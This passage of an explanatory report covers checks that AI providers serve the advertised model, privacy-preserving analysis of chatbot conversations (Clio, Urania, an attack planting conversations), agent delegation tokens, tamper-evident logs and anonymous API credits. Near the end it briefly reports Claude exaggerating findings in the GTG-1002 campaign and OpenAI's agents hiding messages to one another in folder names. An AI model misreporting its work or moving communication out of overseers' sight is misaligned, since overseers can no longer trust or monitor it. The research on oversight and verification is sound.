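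Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the advertised 16-bit version within 300 tokens. It scored above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, using a cut-off that wrongly flags at most 1% of honest batches. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In tests of one model on mixed hardware, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a rare bug, although other ways of combining the gaps helped. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values, as TOPLOC does, and detected the 4-bit weights within two tokens.

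These checks can also find honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes made its service insert Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

Public evidence is difficult mainly because the verifier needs the model's weights. Anyone with the right hardware can run the check on an open model, but the developer of a private model would have to give the weights to an auditor or put them in an enclave. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for evidence that anyone could check on an ordinary processor, while the weights and number of layers stay secret.

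The verifier also needs the prompt and the answer, so checking real traffic means reading real conversations. An auditor can avoid this by sending its own prompts, as long as the provider can't recognise them.

#### Checks without the provider's help

Customers have fewer options if the provider won't cooperate. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews defences against dishonest providers and finds only one check of this kind that a customer can run alone. Model equality testing compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. In a test with an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected various changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. If the model is private, the customer has no trusted copy and can only look for changes from the service's earlier answers.

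False accusations are a serious risk. *CertClaim* (2026) tested several outside checks on coding agents that were supposed to use the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Model equality testing ranked every substitute model as more suspicious than every honest service, but its cut-off flagged 4 of 36 honest cases. Another check flagged 20 of 30 honest cases, and two others flagged none of 36. With so few cases, the true rate of false accusations for those two could still be nearly 10%.

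### What 300 random checks can find

A verifier can save more work by checking only a sample of outputs. Suppose a provider alters 1% of its outputs, and the verifier picks 300 at random and recognises every altered one. Each pick has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered output.

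The same 300 checks are enough whether the provider produces a million outputs or a billion, so a large service needs to check only a tiny fraction of its outputs. But rarer cheating takes many more checks to detect. If the provider alters 0.1% of its outputs, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding an altered one, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance. If it alters one answer in a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one. Sampling therefore gives good evidence against the routine use of a cheaper model, but almost no protection to one person who gets a doctored answer.

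Sampling can also reduce the computation needed for proofs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the whole computation and then proves only randomly chosen parts of it. If b of M parts are false and the verifier checks s of the M parts, the chance of missing every false part is C(M − b, s) / C(M, s), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one false part, this is 1 − s/M. The plan for a 70-billion-parameter model has 161 parts. Checking 16 of them would find a single false part about 10% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 153 checks, so sampling would save almost no work.

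Random checks can also produce false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, 300 checks of an entirely honest provider will produce about three false alarms, with a 95% chance of at least one. A provider that altered 1% of its outputs would produce about six alarms. One audit can't reliably distinguish between these two providers, so the verifier should examine flagged outputs with a stronger method, such as an on-demand proof.

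The provider also mustn't know in advance which outputs the verifier will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model whose developers trained it partly on other people's computers. They used TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches of work, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. If such a system checks one batch in ten and recognises every bad batch it checks, a provider that saves $1 per batch by cheating loses money on average once the penalty for each bad batch caught exceeds $10.

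### The methods compared

| Method | What people must trust | Extra cost | What stays hidden | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proof software | Often hundreds or thousands of times the model's normal running time | The weights, and the prompt if necessary | Anyone with the proof |
| Attestation | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and the software in the enclave | Under 5% on a GPU according to Nvidia; about 48 times the cost of a GPU in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | The weights and the prompts, from the operator and from the other party | Anyone with the report and the expected measurements |
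| Repeated runs | At least one of the providers, and the referee | At least one more full run | Nothing from the providers, who all need the weights and the prompt | The customer and the referee |
| Random checks against a trusted re-run | The verifier, and the random choice of outputs | One fast pass per checked output, plus about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC | Outputs outside the sample; the verifier sees the rest | Anyone with the weights |

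### Ansari's ratings

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares a wider range of tools, rating twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while people use them. Six of these monitor, seven verify and seven enforce rules. The paper counts fifteen as "currently deployable", but this means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. One of the fifteen is reporting test results, and such a report can be a developer's own unsigned account.

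The methods that give stronger evidence are further from use. Ansari rates attested enclaves as "near-term", roughly two to three years away, and zero-knowledge proofs as needing roughly five to ten years of research. The rating for enclaves may be too cautious, because his evidence doesn't include Azure's confidential inference service. He left out Azure's version of OpenAI's service because he considered it largely the same as OpenAI's own.

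Ansari also rates each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who modify a model, each at three levels of capability, and rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the system itself. Attestation falls short because such a state could control the building, the machines and perhaps the chip maker.

In this small exercise, Ansari assigned the ratings himself, mostly from the public documentation of four companies. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Since the second person checked only readiness, the finding about states appears to rest on Ansari's judgement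 alone.

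## What can be learned from people's conversations with AI without reading them?

Policymakers and researchers want to know what people use AI for, including how often they ask a chatbot for legal or medical advice. The answer is spread across millions of private conversations. A developer can publish it without having staff read every conversation. An AI model processes each one, and the developer releases only the sizes and descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic introduced a system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights.

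### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the following steps:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts attributes from each one. A program counts the messages, for example, while a small version of Claude summarises the user's request, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups them into clusters.
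3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger version of Claude reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes clusters that reveal private information. This includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

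Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. In one example from WildChat, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations, a user wanted a caption for a video about why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio put this in a cluster about writing social media captions, which was part of a broader cluster about digital marketing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49.

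To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, so checking the method still required people to read some conversations.

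"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" reports a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations that found no private information in Clio's final clusters. This is decent evidence about ordinary use, but nobody in the test was trying to make the system leak private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) summarises similar systems that other companies have since built. OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, sorts them into categories fixed in advance, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed categories make private details less likely to end up in a description, but they can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. Microsoft's system for health conversations works much like Clio, and Google's also removes personal details before summarising and categorising conversations.

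### An attack and an audit

Annamalai and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from a local copy of Clio. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, could plant conversations in the data, and tried to learn the target's disease.

When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker could confidently name the disease in 17% of cases and was right in all of them. An informed guess without Clio's output would have been right in about 24% of them. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, for which Anthropic hadn't designed Clio's instructions. The attack also became much less effective with more data. Among 100,000 conversations, it worked on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

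Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's final privacy check 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an audit the company commissioned, in which privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters it was about to publish. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

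The two results are compatible, because the Imperial team worked from finished clusters and never tested planted conversations. Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but extremely difficult. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from an enormous amount of traffic and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, in which case the protection depends on how hard it is to insert enough conversations.

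The practical risk to a typical user seems low, but Anthropic can't quantify it, and it could grow if attackers find an easier method of attack. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant and blogger Ted suggests that Clio may not need a mathematical guarantee of privacy if its results stay inside the company. That reasoning doesn't apply to the clusters Anthropic has published.

### Differential privacy

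Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows. In the version that researchers have applied to chatbot logs, the unit of data is one conversation. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method satisfies the definition if, for every possible result,

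Pr(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.72, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. Some systems add a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

For a count, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which large values are much rarer than small ones. One conversation changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4.

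Suppose 1,000 conversations in a dataset are about tax and 3 are about a rare disease. The noise changes each published count by at most 3 about 95% of the time, so the tax figure will usually be between 997 and 1,003, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. The disease figure will usually be between 0 and 6, which is nearly useless.

The same uncertainty protects the people in the small group. An employer might know about two of the three conversations and suspect that a particular employee had the third. An exact count would settle the question. If the employer was 50% sure before seeing the noisy count, it can raise that to at most 73%.

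Each further statistic about the same conversations reveals a little more, and in the simplest accounting the epsilons add up. Ten counts with ε = 1 each have a total epsilon of 10, which in the worst case could take someone from a 50% suspicion to near certainty.

### How much accuracy Urania lost

*Urania*, by Google researchers (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), applies this guarantee to a system like Clio. The system adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each one. A language model then chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds more noise, and passes the most common ones to a model that writes the cluster's description. The guarantee holds whatever that model writes, because it never receives a conversation or a summary of one. With Clio, privacy depends on the model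 following its instructions.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania recovered. The total epsilons in the table are the sums of the values they report for the separate steps.

| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
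| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Urania's formal privacy guarantee is weak for the amount of detail it loses. Even at an epsilon of 5, where most of the topics are already gone, a 50% suspicion can rise to more than 99% in the worst case. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest setting and 300 at the strictest. An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62 to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge rated them separately.

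Urania's noise gave useful protection even at settings that guarantee very little, because real attacks can be much less successful than the mathematical worst case. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with an epsilon of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 15 to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With an epsilon of 50, they were right 58 to 100% of the time.

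The guarantee also covers only one conversation, while a person worried about an illness may have dozens about it. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. *CALLIOPE* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need private clustering. The method counts keywords across all conversations, and a language model proposes topics from the most common keywords. Its guarantee, too, covers a single conversation. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with formal guarantees.

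### Patterns and suspects

These methods can show that many people ask for legal advice, or that a type of misuse is spreading, but they can't find one person planning an attack. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for detecting a single example of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations.

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change the chance of a given output, so a system with ε = 1 can't reliably detect a single conversation about a planned bombing. If its alarm goes off 1% of the time when the data contain no such conversation, adding one can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%.

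Anthropic therefore changes Clio when using it to look for misuse. It removes the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of near-identical requests for search-engine keywords from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but after investigating, Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Spotting such patterns is valuable, but this is monitoring of individual customers, and the privacy tests of the research version do not cover it.

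A regulator deciding whether chatbots need rules on legal advice could use the research version, but an investigator who wants to know what a particular suspect asked needs that person's records and a legal basis for getting them.

### Can outsiders trust the published figures?

A developer that publishes statistics about its own users could choose a question or a week that makes it look good, or leave out an embarrassing cluster of conversations. Readers couldn't tell, because only the developer has the conversations.

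Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in 2026 by letting outsiders design the studies. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the teams received only clusters and totals. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work to Claude that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

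The teams could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Its contractual right of review covered users' privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and details that could help people break its rules. In each study, it edited or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters and told the researchers why. (That figure leaves out one question in the Oxford study, whose results Anthropic withdrew entirely because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.)

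This arrangement makes selective reporting harder, but the researchers still had to trust the data. Anthropic picked partners it already knew, drew the samples, ran the software and reviewed the output. A company that wanted to mislead its partners could leave out conversations before the analysis began.

Honest mistakes are also hard to find when nobody can read the conversations. Claude answers every question, even when a conversation contains little evidence. Anthropic warns that if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in all of them unless it is allowed to answer "nothing". Cluster titles can also make ordinary behaviour sound alarming, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. To measure how common a harm is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories rather than using these clusters.

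Clio's published accuracy figures don't show whether the Oxford team's findings are accurate either, because they come from tests of whether Clio identified topics correctly. The team studied how people feel while using Claude, which is much harder to judge. METR, by contrast, checked Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take without AI against known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated.

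Running the analysis in an enclave could reduce some of the distrust, because an attestation would show which program, questions and noise settings produced the results. Readers would then know that the company had added the noise it promised, which they can't tell from the published numbers. To show that it hadn't left out awkward conversations, the company would also have to make a cryptographic commitment to each conversation as it took place and use a public random number to select the sample.

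None of this would show that Claude's judgements were right. Someone would have to compare them with the text of real conversations, which is possible if some users agree to it. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published full transcripts of interviews that an AI tool had conducted with 1,250 professionals. It cited their consent, although Li (2026) notes that it didn't disclose the full consent process. If people and Claude both categorised a set of volunteered conversations, outsiders could estimate Claude's error rate. They would have to allow for the fact that volunteers probably have less to hide than other users.

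## How can an AI agent show whom it acts for and what it did?

An agent can show whom it acts for by presenting a limited permission that its user has signed. Showing what the agent did takes separate evidence. Its operator can keep a log that nobody can secretly change, and reveal single entries from it. A hotel can't use statistics about millions of conversations to check whether the agent making a booking acts for a real customer, and the customer can't use them to check what the agent did.

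### A permission the user signs

Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. The website may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. If the agent books the wrong hotel, the website's records show that the customer booked it.

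South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose giving agents credentials of their own. They build on two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar app reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way for an identity provider to confirm who the user is. The proposal uses three tokens, which are short signed records:

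- The user's ID token contains information about the person, and the identity provider signs it, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token contains the permission and hashes of the other two tokens. It should also have an expiry time or an address where a website can check whether the user has revoked it. The user signs this one.

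Suppose Maya, an invented customer, wants an agent to book a hotel room for at most £300 by Friday. The process could work as follows:

1. Maya logs in to her identity provider and registers the agent and its public key.
2. Her software writes the permission, adds the two hashes and signs the result.
3. The agent sends the tokens to the hotel's website with its booking request.
4. The website checks the signatures, the hashes, the expiry time and the price.
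5. The website sends a one-time number, which the agent signs with its private key.

The last step protects Maya if somebody copies the tokens. NIST warns that anyone who gets hold of an ordinary access token can use it, and recommends tokens that work only for the holder of a particular key.

South and colleagues want permissions to be mainly fixed limits on resources, such as which files an agent may open. Ordinary software can enforce these limits even if a malicious web page tricks the agent. An instruction such as "don't share anything sensitive" is much less reliable, because a model has to interpret it. A model could translate Maya's plain-language wishes into fixed limits, but somebody should check the translation. The agent could also ask her before doing anything unusual. South and colleagues warn, as does NIST, that people who get too many of these requests start approving them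 without reading them.

#### What the hotel doesn't need to know

The hotel may need to know that Maya is an adult, but it doesn't need her date of birth. South and colleagues describe verifiable credentials as an alternative to OpenID Connect. These credentials allow selective disclosure, in which the holder reveals chosen facts from a signed record and hides the rest. In one common design, the issuer signs a list of commitments, one for each fact. Maya's software opens only the commitment to "over 18", and the hotel checks it against the signed list.

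The permission can reveal too much. A hotel that sees a limit of £300 has a good reason to charge £300. Maya's software could instead hide the limit in a cryptographic commitment, and the agent could give a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within it.

The identity provider may also learn which websites Maya's agent visits. OpenID Connect generally relies on a central provider, which can record these visits if websites contact it to check tokens. A website can check a verifiable credential without contacting the issuer, though it may still have to ask whether Maya has revoked the permission. This check matters less if the permission lasts only an hour. South and colleagues expect hybrid systems that combine OpenID Connect with verifiable credentials to be the most practical, because OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens.

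### Several agents and several shops

Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys credentials whose permissions an agent can narrow but not widen when passing them on. Maya's agent could let a payment agent spend £250 of her £300, but not £350. The cryptography enforces only the upper limit, so a model may still set a poor limit below it.

Revoking an agent's access gets harder when the agent has more than one source of authority. In VERA, a system that the survey covers, an agent shared by two managers keeps its access after one withdraws permission if the other manager's permission independently covers it. That suits a company, but someone who revokes a permission may wrongly assume that the agent has stopped.

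A permission that is valid at every shop can also fail to limit total spending. If each hotel checks Maya's permission separately, her agent could book ten rooms at £300 each. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the amount against an overall limit before issuing a credential for a single transaction. This prevents overspending, but whoever keeps the running total learns about every purchase.

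Companies have started to build parts of such a system for payments. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate and a hash ties that mandate to the contents of the transaction. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for agent checkout, and Visa has one that lets merchants authenticate agents.

### The state of the standards

NIST is still deciding what to recommend. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments on how to apply existing standards to agents. They proposed starting with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use, and left out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one that visits a hotel's website.

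*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses, but the demonstration project was still at the planning stage.

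The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, is at a similar point. On 9 July, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, which is meant to produce common definitions, reference designs and a roadmap for standards. The focus group's first meeting is scheduled for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, and its second for January 2027. Its reports will not be formal ITU standards. *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), from the focus group's parent, ITU-T Study Group 17, lists 25 related pieces of work in the study group. Seventeen of them began in June, and the study group approved none of the 25 at its meeting that month.

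Governments do not yet have a complete way to verify an AI agent's authority. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. She rated existing systems "strong" at identifying the person who approves an action, "partial" at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and "weak" at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". Some governments already offer agent services despite these gaps, such as Abu Dhabi's, which renews trade licences before they expire.

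Finland's Suomi.fi service partly solves this problem by letting other online services check in real time whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. An agent would need something similar for each type of transaction.

### A log that nobody can secretly change

Suppose Maya's agent books a room and she later says she never allowed it. The agent's operator could show her a log, but the operator can edit an ordinary log. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Hashes can make changes to a log detectable, although they can't prevent them.

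The simplest method is a hash chain. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the result together with the previous link in the chain:

link 5 = H(link 4, H(entry 5))

Here H is the hash function. If the operator changes entry 5, link 5 and every later link change. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest link can detect the edit.

A hash chain is inconvenient for proving a single entry, because the verifier has to recompute every later link. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, proving the first one would take the hashes of all 1,048,575 others, or about 34 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

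A hash tree, which some provers also use to commit to a model's weights, makes the proof much shorter. The operator combines the entries' hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains, and publishes it. In a log with eight entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 is in the log by giving the verifier that entry and three hashes:

| Step | The operator supplies | The verifier calculates |
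|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 | The hash of entry 3 |
| 2 | The hash of entry 4 | The combined hash of entries 3–4 |
| 3 | The combined hash of entries 1–2 | The combined hash of entries 1–4 |
| 4 | The combined hash of entries 5–8 | The root |

If the result matches the published root, entry 3 was in the log when the operator published that root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a proof for about a billion entries needs 30, or 960 bytes.

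The proof doesn't reveal the other entries if the operator mixes a secret random number into each one, as in a commitment. The random numbers also make deletion possible. The operator can erase an old entry and its random number but keep the hash, so the rest of the log still works. Nobody can then prove what the erased entry contained.

The operator also has to publish the root often and in a place where everyone sees the same one. If it publishes once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite recent entries. If it could send Maya and the hotel different roots, it could keep two contradictory logs and give each party a valid proof. When the log grows, another short proof can show that the new tree contains all the old entries unchanged.

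Each entry can include a hash of the permission the agent was using, which links the action to that permission. In Maya's dispute, the operator would reveal one entry containing the time, hotel, price and this hash, and the hotel would show the permission it received. If the hash of that permission matches the one in the entry and the price is under £300, Maya's key authorised a booking of this type. That doesn't show that she understood what she was approving, or that the hotel was a sensible choice.

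### Actions that never reached the log

If an agent makes 1,000 purchases and its operator logs 999, all 999 entries have valid proofs and the hash tree has no visible gap. Zhao proved that a log written by the agent can't rule out omissions, and hashing doesn't change that. Hashing also preserves false entries, such as the findings that Claude exaggerated during the GTG-1002 campaign.

Records from other parties are therefore essential. A company can make its agents send every request through a gateway that holds the necessary passwords and logs each request before forwarding it. The agents can't use those passwords without leaving a record. Websites can also sign receipts, as in Google's payment protocol, and Maya's software can compare them with the log. The comparison would reveal a missing entry unless the operator and the website colluded.

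These measures cover only the routes somebody thought to record. A gateway that recorded only emails and purchases would have missed the messages OpenAI's agents left one another in folder names.

Even for recorded actions, proving that something didn't happen is harder than proving that it did. Maya might want evidence that her agent never contacted a company called Harrow. With a chronological log, the operator would have to show her every entry. If the operator also kept a tree of entries sorted by company name, it could show her just two neighbouring entries, such as Harris and Hart, where Harrow would have appeared between them. Somebody would have to check that the tree was sorted correctly, and the proof would reveal that the agent had contacted Harris and Hart.

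### A permanent identifier would make tracking easy

Permissions and logs both need a way to identify the agent. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session, much as an aircraft registration identifies a particular Boeing 747. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, which would help investigators after an accident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that others could use the identifier to restrict the particular agent causing harm.

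The main objection is that websites could use the same identifier to track the user. *AICID* (2026) proposes permanent identifiers for AI systems that contribute to research. Each identifier has a public record that names the system's human operator and lists its works. This seems fine for scientific papers, whose authors normally want credit. But if Maya's agent used one identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a newspaper, anyone who combined their records could see everything it did for her at all three. Leaving her name out of the public record would hardly help, because a single delivery address would be enough to link her to all of that activity.

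Even a few linked tasks reveal more about a person than a single one does, as Duan and colleagues found in their profiling experiment.

#### Separate identifiers

An agent can avoid this by using a different identifier on each website, which its software could create by hashing a secret key together with the website's name. The pharmacy would see the same identifier on every visit, so it could recognise a returning customer or ban an abusive one, but it couldn't match that identifier with the one the bank sees. South and colleagues similarly suggest separate credentials for work and private life, which would also let services reject an attempt to use work documents for a personal form.

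The rest of the credential has to change too. In the three-token design, the delegation token contains hashes of the user's and agent's ID tokens. If the agent shows the same tokens everywhere, those hashes become a permanent identifier. Selective disclosure has a similar weakness, because the issuer's signature looks the same each time. To avoid this, the issuer can supply many single-use copies of the credential, or the agent can prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature without showing it. Neither method helps if Maya gives every shop the same email address and card number.

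Separate identifiers also help people who break the rules. Someone banned by one website can start over on another, or return to the first with a new secret. South and colleagues discuss combining delegation with personhood credentials, which show that a real person is behind an agent without necessarily revealing who. If each person could get only one such credential, a website could enforce its bans without learning anyone's name.

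#### Identification only when the risk justifies it

Chan thinks identifiers are most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, for example when they make financial transactions or contact real people. A website could therefore require no identification from an agent that reads a public page, a site-specific identifier from one that posts comments, and a verified identity from one that transfers money.

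This seems like the right default, but websites would have an incentive to exaggerate the risk. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that parties dealing with agents could demand more information as agents take on more complex roles. A shop that profits from customer data could claim that every purchase requires a name, so someone other than the shop would have to set the threshold for requiring one.

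Judging each action separately also misses harm that builds up. 10,000 anonymous comments from one person can ruin a forum, even if each is harmless alone. A forum can limit how much each person posts without learning who they are. The same technique lets people pay for AI models anonymously.

### Paying for a model anonymously

An AI provider usually knows its customers from their email addresses or payment cards, so it can link all their requests. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal, describe how a user could pay once and then make thousands of requests that the provider can't link to her or to one another. (Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum.)

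The user picks a secret key and pays a deposit into a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of her key to a hash tree of all depositors. With each request, she sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the provider that her key is in the tree and that she has enough credit, without revealing which deposit is hers.

#### Proving that enough credit remains

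Each request uses a numbered ticket, starting from 0, and the number stays secret. The user can use ticket i only if

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

where C is the maximum price of a request, D is the deposit and R is the total of her refunds. She gets a signed refund whenever a request costs less than the maximum.

If she deposits $100 and the maximum price per request is $0.50, she can make 200 requests without refunds. If each request actually costs $0.20, she gets $0.30 back each time and can make 498 requests before her remaining $0.40 is too little to cover another maximum charge. The proof adds up the refunds without showing them to the provider. As described, it checks the provider's signature on each refund but not whether the user has counted a refund twice, so a working version would also need that check.

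#### Losing the deposit

To save money, a cheat might use the same ticket for two different requests. The scheme prevents this by making each request reveal one point on a secret line:

y = k + a × x

Here x is a hash of the request, and the slope a depends on the key and the ticket number. Suppose k is 7 and a is 3. A request with x = 2 reveals the point (2, 13). This point doesn't determine the key, because many other lines pass through it, including the one with k = 11 and a = 1.

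If she reuses the ticket for a request with x = 5, she reveals a second point, (5, 22). Anyone can then calculate the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and the key, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Whoever has the key can claim her deposit. Real keys are numbers too large to guess. The provider notices the reuse because each ticket produces a unique code, which the user has to send with the request.

A forum could use the same method by giving each person ten tickets a day. Anyone who posted an eleventh time would have to reuse a ticket, which would expose their key.

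#### What could still identify the user

One weakness, raised in a reply to *ZK API Usage Credits*, is that the deposit is a public transaction and the exchange where the user bought the currency probably knows her name. Observers could learn that she uses a private AI service, although not what she asks.

The requests themselves can also be linked to each other. A former Hugging Face engineer replied that response times, answer lengths and refund amounts differ systematically between users, so a provider could group requests by these patterns. He cited a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, that let an attacker tell almost perfectly from response times whether two requests began with the same text. The developers have fixed that flaw, but he argued that any server that reuses work between requests has a similar weakness unless its operator takes precautions. He suggested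 selling answers in a few standard sizes at fixed prices, which he estimated would add 20 to 40% to the cost.

An agent's requests are even easier to link, because so much of their text repeats from one step to the next. A provider that sees the same 20,000 words in two requests can link them just by comparing the text. The scheme therefore protects someone who asks unrelated questions much better than someone whose agent works on one task all day. Hiding the prompts as well would require something like an enclave.

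The post includes no measurements of how long the proofs take. A developer who built a demonstration of most of the proposal left out the anonymous rate limits and penalties because they would have complicated the demonstration and slowed the proofs. It is too early to say whether the full scheme would be fast enough for a chatbot.

### Who decides that a rule was broken?

Arithmetic can establish whether someone used a ticket twice or whether a hotel cost more than £300, but not whether a prompt was a request for help with a weapon or a question from a worried parent.

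For such cases, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if it decides a user broke its policies. The provider can't keep the money, so it gains nothing directly from false accusations. The blockchain records each penalty, so anyone can see how often the provider imposes one.

This is a fairly weak check on the provider, which remains both accuser and judge. The provider loses little by destroying a deposit, so it might punish doubtful cases to be safe. It doesn't have to attach evidence. If it publishes only a hash of the prompt, outsiders can count the penalties but can't tell whether they were justified. If it publishes the prompt itself, it may expose the user. The proposal also doesn't explain how the contract finds the right deposit, since the ticket's code isn't supposed to be linkable to the deposit.

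An independent panel could hear appeals. The user could prove in zero knowledge that she holds the key behind the disputed ticket, without giving her name. The panel could also confirm that the prompt is genuine, because each request's proof covers a hash of the prompt. The panel would still have to read the prompt, and both sides would have to accept its judgement.

Anonymity would also make some rule-breaking harder to notice. GTG-1002, for example, was visible only in the pattern across many requests. If a provider couldn't link requests, it could punish only those that individually broke a rule, and an attacker who split the work into small enough pieces would keep both deposits.

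## Who can demand evidence from AI developers, and on what terms?

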